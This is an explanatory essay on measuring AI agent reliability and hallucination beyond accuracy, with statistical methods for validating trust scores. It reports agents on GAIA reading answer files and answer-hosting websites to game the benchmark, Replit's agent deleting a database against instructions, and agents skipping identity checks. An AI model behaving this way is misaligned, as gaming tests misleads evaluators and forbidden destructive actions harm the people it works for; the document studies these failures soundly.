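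Comparing an agent's predictability with a simple baseline removes most of the effect of accuracy. The baseline is an agent with the same accuracy, a, that gives a as its confidence on every task. It doesn't distinguish any task from another, and its predictability is 1 − a(1 − a). For GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, the baseline would score 0.76, compared with the model's actual 0.69. On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents clearly beat their baselines, including GPT-5.5, with 0.80 against 0.77. GPT-5.2 matches its baseline, and the other twelve do worse. The confidence those twelve stated contained some information about which answers were right, but miscalibration lowered their scores more than that information raised them.

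Rabanser and colleagues warn against judging predictability by calibration alone. They note that error ranking has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has worsened in some of the newest models. They suggest that failure is easier to foresee on τ-bench because the agent's actions are more limited and a simulated customer reacts to them. They also defend measuring confidence by asking the agent how confident it is. Most users of commercial models have to rely on this method because they can't see the internal probabilities that other methods need.

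### Robustness and safety

The robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy. They are new tests of accuracy, like HANS for BERT, and cover only the changes that the evaluators thought of.

Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to tool failures, and the researchers conclude that models handle genuine technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in wording. The test may have been too mild to show that models handle failures well. In the published outline of the procedure, 20% of calls fail at first, but the testing program then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only 10.5% of the faults survive all three retries, so an agent would see a failure in about 2% of its calls. If the test was this mild, GPT-5.2's drop on GAIA is more striking.

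Robustness to rewording varied more between agents. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. The versions are meant to have the same meaning but may differ in difficulty. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Easier versions like this could offset losses on harder ones and make an agent look more robust than it is.

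For safety, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The paper describes harm scores as generally high, which would mean most violations were mild, but the tracker's figures don't fit this well. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench runs and had a harm score of 0.40, so its average violation had a weight of 0.6, on a scale where medium severity counts as 0.5 and high severity as 1.

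With 26 tasks and five runs of each, 6.4% is about eight runs. GPT-5.2, at 5.1%, had about two fewer, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers also list as a limitation that they did not compare GPT-4o's judgements with human ones.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have warned of well-known accidents, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a company's database despite instructions forbidding it. They match each accident to a measure that covers the same kind of failure, but they did not test the systems involved. The matches make their choice of measures more plausible, without showing that these systems would have scored low before the accidents or that other agents with equally low scores go on to cause similar ones.

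### How independent is the overall score?

The correlations below, calculated from the Princeton figures, show how closely each measure follows accuracy. They use the averages of the two test sets for all 15 agents.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.93 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Error ranking (AUROC) | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
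| Robustness | 0.31 |

Overall reliability follows accuracy very closely, but over a much narrower range. The weakest agent, with an average accuracy of 16.7%, already has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the highest reliability score is 0.87. This narrow range is consistent with the researchers' emphasis that reliability has improved little over 24 months while accuracy has climbed.

The narrow range comes partly from the formulas. The weakest agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, so better agents can gain at most 0.08. It also scores 0.72 for consistency, in part because regular failures count as consistent behavior. Comparing the slopes of the two trends is therefore a poor way to judge how fast agents are becoming dependable. Individual measures, such as GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA, are more informative.

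The three measures with lower correlations may provide information that accuracy doesn't, but the correlations are uncertain. With 15 agents, a measured correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.8. AUROC's correlation with accuracy also depends on the test set, and is −0.32 on GAIA alone.

No independent group seems to have repeated the tests, and the tracker has no results for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent program for each test set. A different program for searching the web or calling tools might change a model's results considerably.

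### Won't capable agents be reliable anyway?

The paper answers the objection that separate measures of reliability may be unnecessary if accuracy keeps rising. An agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully claim full confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ, as the two in the 60% example do. Developers can study and guard against failures that always occur on the same tasks.

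The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%, since outcome consistency can't fall below 0.81 at 95% accuracy. But two agents with 95% accuracy can still differ in a way that matters to users, such as a company that repeats the same process every day. An agent that always solves the same 95% of tasks will succeed five times in a row on 95% of all tasks, while an agent with a 95% chance on every task will do so on only about 77%. At high accuracy, the share of tasks solved in all k runs, called pass^k, shows this difference more clearly than outcome consistency does.

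More examples of real agents with similar accuracy but different consistency would strengthen the reply. On GAIA, one pair of agents with accuracies of 52.5% and 54.7% differs only slightly in outcome consistency (0.73 and 0.76). The contrast is clearer at lower accuracy, where an agent that is right 25.7% of the time has a consistency of 0.82 and one that is right 34.4% of the time has a consistency of 0.58. Part of this gap arises because the lowest possible consistency is higher for the less accurate agent (0.24 compared with 0.10).

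The researchers also consider the objection that some kinds of reliability are undesirable. Someone who uses a model to generate ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past obstacles that stop a more rigid one. The researchers leave it to users to drop or reweight the measures of these kinds of reliability.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

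Errors in a test can make an agent's confidence look misplaced. Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contain errors such as a wrong target state or an ambiguous instruction. An agent that solves such a task correctly and reports high confidence counts as wrong and overconfident.

Earlier tracker pages give GPT-5.2's results on both versions at its highest reasoning setting, in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

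| | Original 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The calibration score rises by 0.13 without any change in the model. AUROC improves by about as much, presumably because the wrong keys had marked confident, correct solutions as failures. From these figures, accuracy on the 24 tasks left out works out to about 34%. Those tasks may also have been harder, so isolating the effect of the wrong keys would require correcting them and regrading the same runs. Rabanser and colleagues found better predictability on the verified tasks for nearly all agents, but no dependable improvement in consistency or robustness. An agent that gets the same result every time is consistent even if the key is wrong.

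GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could find the answers. After releasing their preprint, the researchers discovered that agents could access a file containing the correct answer to each question. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host its answers. The final results come from runs that blocked these shortcuts. An agent that looks up an answer can be accurate, consistent and justifiably confident, so none of these measures would have exposed the cheating, which was found by inspecting how the agents worked.

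### Why accuracy rewards guessing

For language models that answer questions without tools, a simpler reliability measure is how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Both responses count the same toward accuracy, because neither is correct.

Suppose a model faces 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 60 and has no idea about the other 40. If it declines to answer those 40, its accuracy is 60%. If it guesses, it gets about ten of them right, so its accuracy rises to about 70%, but it also gives about 30 wrong answers. Ranking models by accuracy therefore favors the version that guesses.

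Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a main reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence is that developers tune them to do well on tests, most of which give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They trace these errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If the model can't distinguish false statements from true ones at that stage, statistical pressure will lead it to produce some false ones.

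A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0 when c = 0, so guessing always helps, but it rises to 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. In the example, a penalty of 1 gives the guessing model 70 − 30 = 40 points and the honest one 60.

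Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the benchmarks that dominate public rankings are scored, and they do not think additional hallucination tests would be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also criticizes how benchmarks are scored. Of those it discusses, only WildBench gives partial credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with minor fabrications.

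Accuracy scores reward guessing, but whether that explains how models behave is an empirical question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So incentives can change how often a model guesses, although the experiment doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks.

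### Accuracy and hallucination rates

The AA-Omniscience test applies a penalty of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, scores a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

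*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a best net score of 4.8 when the test appeared in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero, so the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores have risen quickly since then, but the most accurate model has often not had the best net score. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy with 57%, but third on net score with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer. Its net score of 20 means that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, or 86% of those it didn't get right.

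Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) is a revised version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. A different model leads on each of its three measures.

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so we can estimate how each would handle 100 questions.

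| Of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | 37 |

(The second column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gets nine more questions right than Carbon, but it also gives 17 more wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Fable. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which won't suit every user.

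A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was far from the top for accuracy or net score. A model can reach 0% by refusing every question. Gemini 4 Argon must also decline often, since its 4% rate and its place outside the top three on net score imply an accuracy of at most 48%. The hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy, but it does add information, because two models that are both right 60% of the time may be wrong 5% or 40% of the time.

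It also doesn't show how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model declines 40 questions, it might have got all 40 wrong, or it might have got 20 of them right. To distinguish these cases, evaluators would need to make the model answer every question and compute the AUROC of its confidence.

Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions, so developers could train their models on those. There is little sign of this so far. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

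Answer keys are a source of error here, as they are in τ-bench. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which also tests short factual answers, notes that an answer may fail to match the key because the key lacks a valid alternative name. Models that rarely decline to answer will encounter more of these gaps, so an incomplete key makes them look more prone to hallucination than they are.

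## What comparison would show that a trust measure adds to accuracy?

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ in consistency or calibration, but that difference alone doesn't show that a trust score predicts failures. The score may reflect a small difference in accuracy that the evaluation was too short to detect, or it may repeat information from a measure that is easier to obtain. The six tests below rule out such explanations. Researchers can run them in order and stop when a score fails one.

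| Test | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Compare equally accurate models with and without a planted fault | The score follows accuracy or reacts to something harmless |
| Predict later failures from accuracy, then from accuracy and the score, in unseen models | The score fits past results but doesn't predict new ones |
| Add cheap rivals to the prediction | Confidence or more accuracy testing gives the same information |
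| Remove each component of the score | One part, perhaps accuracy itself, does all the work |
| Use types of failure that played no part in the design | The designers built the score around the failures it detects |
| Count errors avoided against cases needlessly referred | Better predictions don't lead to better decisions |

### Planted faults and clean controls

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends accelerated testing, which engineers use when failures are too rare to wait for. With AI systems, this can mean running more tasks, damaging the inputs, or making the environment harsher, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory or making its tools fail.

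Researchers who plant a fault also know which models have it. To test whether a score detects classifiers that learned from false labels, they could add a small sticker to 5% of their training photographs of skin lesions. For half of the classifiers, they would label every photograph with a sticker "benign", and for the other half they would keep the correct labels. All the classifiers should be about equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, which have no sticker. But the classifiers trained on false labels will tend to miss a malignant lesion that has a sticker beside it.

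The controls need stickers too, because otherwise the stickers, rather than the false labels, might change the score. Whoever computes the scores shouldn't know which classifiers are faulty. If the fault lowers accuracy slightly, stopping the controls' training early to match their accuracy creates a new difference between the groups, since shorter training can also change a network's confidence. Where no suitable pairs exist, effective robustness offers a similar comparison against a trend line.

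### How equal is equal accuracy?

Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 cases right look equally accurate. If they answered separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0134

and 1.96 times this is 0.026. The true difference could therefore be as large as 2.6 percentage points in either direction, about a quarter of either model's errors. A trust score that favours the better model might only be following that hidden difference.

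Testing both models on the same cases helps, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let b be the share of cases that only one model gets right and c the share that only the other gets right. The standard error is then

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

With b and c both at 3% and n = 1,000, the uncertainty falls to 1.5 points either way. Models trained with the same recipe, such as the copies of BERT, can realistically disagree this rarely. But if the two models' errors were unrelated, b and c would each be 9%, and the uncertainty would be 2.6 points again.

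Small samples often miss real differences between models, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two models perform equally well. To test whether their performance is close enough, researchers should choose a margin in advance and try to reject two hypotheses: that the first model is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least the margin. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* uses this method to show that a simplified warning score performs like a logistic regression, with a margin of 0.001 on the share of alarms that are correct.

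At 90% accuracy, a margin of one percentage point is strict enough for most purposes. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate models are within that margin, researchers need about 5,100 cases if both models are tested on the same cases and disagree at the rate above, or about 15,400 cases per model if they are tested on separate samples.

Matching models on measured accuracy can also create differences between them. Suppose classifiers from one training recipe have a true accuracy of 88% on average, and those from another average 92%. If a researcher picks only classifiers measured at 90%, most from the weaker recipe will have tested above their true accuracy and most from the stronger recipe below it, so the two groups' accuracies will differ on new cases. The remedy is to measure the chosen models again on fresh cases before comparing their trust scores.

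### Predicting later failures

Planted faults are artificial, so a score should also predict failures that occur naturally. To test this, researchers measure accuracy and the score, record later failures, and fit two equations. The first predicts failure from accuracy alone, and the second from accuracy and the score. If the second predicts better, the score adds information that accuracy lacks. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity and use it to judge, for example, whether a new personality test predicts job performance beyond existing tests. Medical statisticians make the same comparison when they test whether a new blood marker improves predictions based on age and blood pressure.

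The comparison usually starts with the likelihood-ratio test, which *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) recommends as the first criterion. The likelihood is the probability that an equation assigns to the outcomes that occurred. The test statistic is twice the rise in the logarithm of the likelihood when the new measure is added to the equation. If the measure adds nothing, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A rise in the log-likelihood from −120 to −117 gives a statistic of 6 and a p-value of about 0.014.

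After testing whether a marker changes the true risks, a second significance test on the AUC (the AUROC for separating people who fall ill from people who don't) adds nothing. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, prove that a marker leaves the AUC unchanged if and only if it leaves the true risks unchanged. They recommend testing once and then estimating the size of the gain.

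The usual test for a difference in AUC also often misses real improvements. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated studies of 500 patients. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as it should, and the AUC test at most 0.6% of the time. When the marker was useful, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in 90.5% of the studies in one setting, and the AUC test in only 35.9%. A trust score could therefore add information even if the AUC test finds no significant improvement.

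Another popular measure, the net reclassification index (NRI), has the opposite defect, in that it can make a useless marker look useful. It rises when a marker raises the predicted risk of people who fall ill and lowers that of people who stay well. Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, applied it to four markers with no predictive value. The result was significant in 63.0% of simulated studies on the data used to fit the equations, and in 18.8% to 34.4% on separate test data. Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that the index is likely to be positive for a useless marker even on a large test set. Cook points out that this can happen particularly when the predicted risks are badly calibrated.

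A measure can be a statistically significant predictor and still add little accuracy. One study that Vickers and his co-authors cite found that a marker of inflammation predicted heart disease with a p-value of 0.03, but it raised the AUC only from 0.773 to 0.783. To measure the gain fairly, researchers have to take the equations with and without the extra measure and apply them, without changing them, to models that weren't used to fit them, because an extra measure always seems to help on the data used to fit it. If 20 of the models are copies from one training recipe, all 20 should be used for fitting or all 20 for testing.

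The comparison must also use failures that happen after the agents are scored. Rabanser and colleagues matched their measures to accidents that had already happened. A forward test would require researchers to publish the scores of many agents first, then count each agent's accidents and record how much work it did.

Counting accidents is also difficult, because they tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues show the effect of clustering in records of how often human drivers took over from self-driving test cars. Waymo's rate of takeovers per mile seemed to fall over time, with a slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. Correcting for clustering raised the standard error to 0.016, so the slope was no longer distinguishable from zero.

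People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers on mental health. The intraclass correlation between their ratings was only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. When outcomes are this noisy, even an excellent trust score would appear to predict little.

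### The trap of a noisy control

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe a more serious problem, which is that controlling for an imprecise measure of a confounder may not remove its effect. Deaths in swimming pools rise on days when people buy more ice cream, because both increase with the temperature. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the connection. But suppose that researchers have only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40 (meaning that 40% of the variance in the ratings isn't error). In 10,000 simulated data sets of 120 days each, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time after the researchers controlled for those ratings.

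Accuracy on a test set is a noisy control of the same kind. It depends partly on which items happen to be sampled, and any one test covers only part of the ability that matters in use. Let A be a model's measured accuracy, T its trust score and S its later success in deployment. Suppose all three have a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden general ability and are otherwise unrelated. Then any two of them have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

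The partial correlation of T and S given A measures how closely they are related after removing what A predicts of each:

(r_TS − r_TA × r_SA)/√((1 − r_TA²)(1 − r_SA²))

With all three correlations at 0.81, this is

(0.81 − 0.81²)/(1 − 0.81²) = 0.1539/0.3439 ≈ 0.45

The trust score contains only ability and noise, but it seems to add a good deal to accuracy because two models with the same measured accuracy can still differ in ability. The more capable model tends to have a higher trust score and to succeed more.

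A partial correlation of 0.45 is significant at the 5% level with 21 models. With n models, the test statistic is r√((n − 3)/(1 − r²)), which gives 2.12 for n = 21, just above the required 2.10. With 40 models, about four in five such studies would give a significant result. Collecting more models makes the false conclusion more likely, because the 0.45 isn't due to sampling error. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same in other settings. With correlations of 0.2 and 30,000 people, controlling for a measure with a reliability of 0.8 still gave false positives 25% of the time, rising to 76% at a reliability of 0.4.

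Psychologists often treat a reliability of 0.8 as good enough. "Measurement Without Validity" applies similar thresholds to the evaluation of AI agents and warns that these thresholds could become compliance checkboxes. A score that reaches 0.8 is interpretable but may still be unsafe to rely on as a control.

Researchers can reduce the leftover correlation by measuring accuracy on several tests. The following result holds if each test correlates 0.9 with ability and the tests share no other errors.

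| Accuracy tests in the control | Partial correlation of T and S |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 |

More cases from the same test would help less, because they would reduce sampling error but the test still might not cover what matters in deployment.

Researchers can also account for measurement error in the analysis. If they know that A correlates 0.9 with ability, they can divide its correlations with T and S by 0.9 to get 0.9 for each. The numerator of the formula becomes 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so the false effect disappears. Structural equation models do this for many measures at once, using several tests to estimate how noisy each measure is.

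Westfall and Yarkoni compared ordinary regression with structural equation models, using data from 604 adults who had taken two personality tests. Both tests are supposed to measure three of the same traits. In the regressions, the two tests' measures of a trait often seemed to predict the same behaviour independently of each other, but this almost never happened in the structural equation models.

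With only one accuracy test, its reliability is unknown, but researchers can repeat the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. In the personality data, a trait called Honesty-Humility predicted drug use beyond the older test only if the measures had a reliability of at least 0.78. Their average estimated reliability was 0.74, so the evidence was weak at best.

The same correction helps test discriminant validity, the psychologists' term for evidence that two measures measure different things. A and T correlate 0.81, but dividing by 0.9 × 0.9 raises the correlation to 1, so they measure the same ability. Accuracy and the trust score can both remain significant in one equation even when they measure the same thing. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that when two measures with a reliability of 0.8 reflect a single trait that correlates 0.5 with the outcome, both will be significant more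 than 65% of the time in a sample of 300.

Correcting for error requires a larger sample. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real contribution in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with a strong confounder.

| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
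| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

For a whole-model score, each model counts as one case, however many questions it answers. The 15 agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested are far too few to show whether such a score adds to accuracy, and so are most collections of language models. A per-prediction score is easier to test because each answer is a case.

### Rivals, missing parts and new failures

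In the example, adding the trust score to accuracy raises the explained variance in later success from 66% to 72%. A second accuracy test that also correlates 0.9 with ability would raise it by the same amount, so anyone who only wants better predictions can use whichever costs less. To support the claim that the trust score measures something other than accuracy, researchers have to show that adding it improves predictions more than adding the second test does.

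For a per-prediction score, the main comparison is with softmax confidence, computed without rounding errors and rescaled where that helps. A whole-model score can be compared with accuracy on a second test set, the share of cases below a confidence threshold, and predictions from existing benchmark results, among other measures. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes *BenchPress*, a method that estimates a model's score on one benchmark from known scores on other benchmarks, and examines the method's errors on 133 benchmarks. If existing results can predict how models will do on a new test of failures, a trust score has to improve on that prediction. Small prediction errors alone don't show that a method is useful, since results are easy to guess on a test where all models score about the same.

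Researchers should compare the trust score directly with alternative measures. Westfall and Yarkoni show that putting a new measure and an old one into the same equation, then calling the new one better because only it is significant, can have a false-positive rate of 50% to 65%, depending on the sample size. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes a paired permutation test, which avoids this problem. The test randomly decides for each case whether to swap the errors of the two predictions, then recalculates the average difference across all cases. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the real one.

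If the score still does better, researchers should then remove its components one at a time. A score whose formula includes accuracy has to work without it. If a score uses information that people supply, researchers should withhold it, for example by retraining PaTAS on the poisoned digits with every label marked as trusted. They can also replace a component with random numbers in the same range. If the predictions stay just as good, that component contributed nothing, and the simpler score should replace the original.

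Even a score that passes may work only for the failures its designers had in mind, much as ConfidNet did well on tissue images but not on wildlife photographs. It is safest for a different team to choose and plant the new faults without seeing the formula. If the score detects these faults too, the result supports a general claim about it; otherwise, the claim should be limited to the types of fault it has already detected.

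### Errors avoided and cases needlessly referred

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier and sends doubtful cases to a specialist. Pan and colleagues point out that average accuracy captures neither missed failures nor unnecessary overrides, the two things that matter here. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, puts both on one scale. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the method with prostate biopsies. As with the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, a risk threshold of 10% implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as intervening needlessly.

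To apply the method to referrals, count a wrong answer as the disease and a referral as the biopsy. For a threshold t,

net benefit = (errors referred − correct answers referred × t/(1 − t))/all cases

This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 cases, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong. The threshold is 10%, so nine needless referrals offset the benefit of one caught error.

| Policy | Errors referred | Correct answers referred | Net benefit per 1,000 cases |
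|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer everything | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Use confidence | 60 | 140 | 44.4 |
| Use confidence and the trust score | 66 | 134 | 51.1 |

Using the trust score leads to six more caught errors and six fewer needless referrals to the specialist per 1,000 cases. If the avoided referrals are counted as equivalent to 0.7 caught errors, the total benefit is equivalent to 6.7 extra caught errors. An error should count as caught only if the specialist corrects it.

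Computing the score may also take extra work, such as running an agent five times. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues would ask how many cases the user would be willing to score to find one error if the score were perfect. If the answer is 500, the gain drops by 1/500, or 2 per 1,000, to 4.7.

People disagree about the threshold, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. In the biopsy example, the curve stops at 20% because Vickers and colleagues think no patient or doctor should require a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. At thresholds below 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone is better than using the prediction model. Similarly, a trust score has no value to a user who thinks errors are so harmful that a person should check every case.

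*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that at a threshold of 50%, a missed disease and a false alarm count equally, so a diagnostic model's net benefit equals its accuracy minus the share of healthy people. Choosing the most accurate model is therefore right for a user who considers the two errors equally bad, but may be wrong for others. Net benefit can also help a user choose between a model that ranks patients better and one that is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, mentions two prostate cancer models, one of which had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated.

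Vickers and colleagues consider statistical significance largely irrelevant to choosing between options. Someone in a hurry should take the bus that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35, even if the difference isn't significant. That is sensible for a user who has to choose today. But a claim that a score adds to accuracy is a prediction about other users, and it needs a confidence interval.

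### A protocol for a hypothetical score

A hypothetical "support score" for skin-lesion classifiers estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the answer for each photograph depends on training examples with reliable labels. A classifier's overall score is the mean over ordinary test photographs. The score's designers claim that, of two equally accurate classifiers, the one with the lower overall score will make more errors at new clinics. They also claim that referring low-scoring photographs prevents errors.

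1. Publish the formula, its settings, the rivals and the smallest useful effects before training anything. Here these effects are an AUROC of 0.70 for recognizing faulty classifiers and a gain of 5 caught errors per 1,000 cases. Count an answer as wrong if a biopsy contradicts it, so that the outcome doesn't depend on raters' opinions.
2. Train 50 pairs of classifiers with the sticker design, one faulty and one clean in each pair. Test them all on the same 5,200 ordinary photographs and keep the pairs whose accuracies are equivalent within one point. If the classifiers are truly equal and disagree on 6% of cases, about 40 pairs will qualify. Compute the AUROC of the support score and of each rival for telling faulty classifiers from clean ones.
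3. Train another 480 classifiers, 20 from each of 24 recipes that differ in architecture, training data or method. Measure accuracy on four sets of 2,000 photographs, each from a different clinic, and the error rate on 10,000 photographs from clinics that supplied no other data. Using 12 recipes, fit one equation with the four accuracies and the rivals, one that also includes the support score, and one that includes a fifth accuracy test instead. Then predict the error rates for the other 12 recipes, and compare the equations with a paired permutation test that swaps whole recipes.
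4. Repeat step 3 without each component of the score in turn, starting with the information about labels.
5. Have another team plant two new faults, such as leaving one skin type out of the training data, with 50 new pairs for each.
6. On the 10,000 photographs from new clinics, compare referral by confidence with referral by confidence and the support score, at thresholds from 5% to 20%. Set the rules for both on other photographs.

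With 40 pairs, a useless score would have an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of experiments, while a score with a true AUROC of 0.75 would almost always have a measured AUROC significantly different from 0.5. Judging by Westfall and Yarkoni's figures, step 3 needs 180 to 400 independent models to detect a moderate effect. Classifiers from one recipe are not independent, so 480 leave little margin, and the experiment could easily miss a small effect. In step 6, if 3% of the cases are errors that only one of the two policies refers, the gain at a threshold of 10% is uncertain by about 3.4 per 1,000 in either direction.

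Suppose step 2 gives an AUROC of 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.67. The whole interval is below 0.70, so the score isn't useful for recognizing classifiers with this fault. An AUROC of 0.60, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.72, would be inconclusive, and more pairs would be needed.

The claim about new clinics would be in doubt if, in step 3, the equation with the support score predicted the unseen recipes no better than the equation with a fifth accuracy test. The score would then improve predictions no more than labelling another 2,000 photographs would. If referral also caught only 1 more error per 1,000 cases, with an interval of −2.4 to 4.4, the result would exclude the useful gain of 5 that the designers had promised. Together these results would refute the claim that the support score usefully complements accuracy for these classifiers, even if its coefficient were still significant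 in the 12 recipes used to fit the equations.
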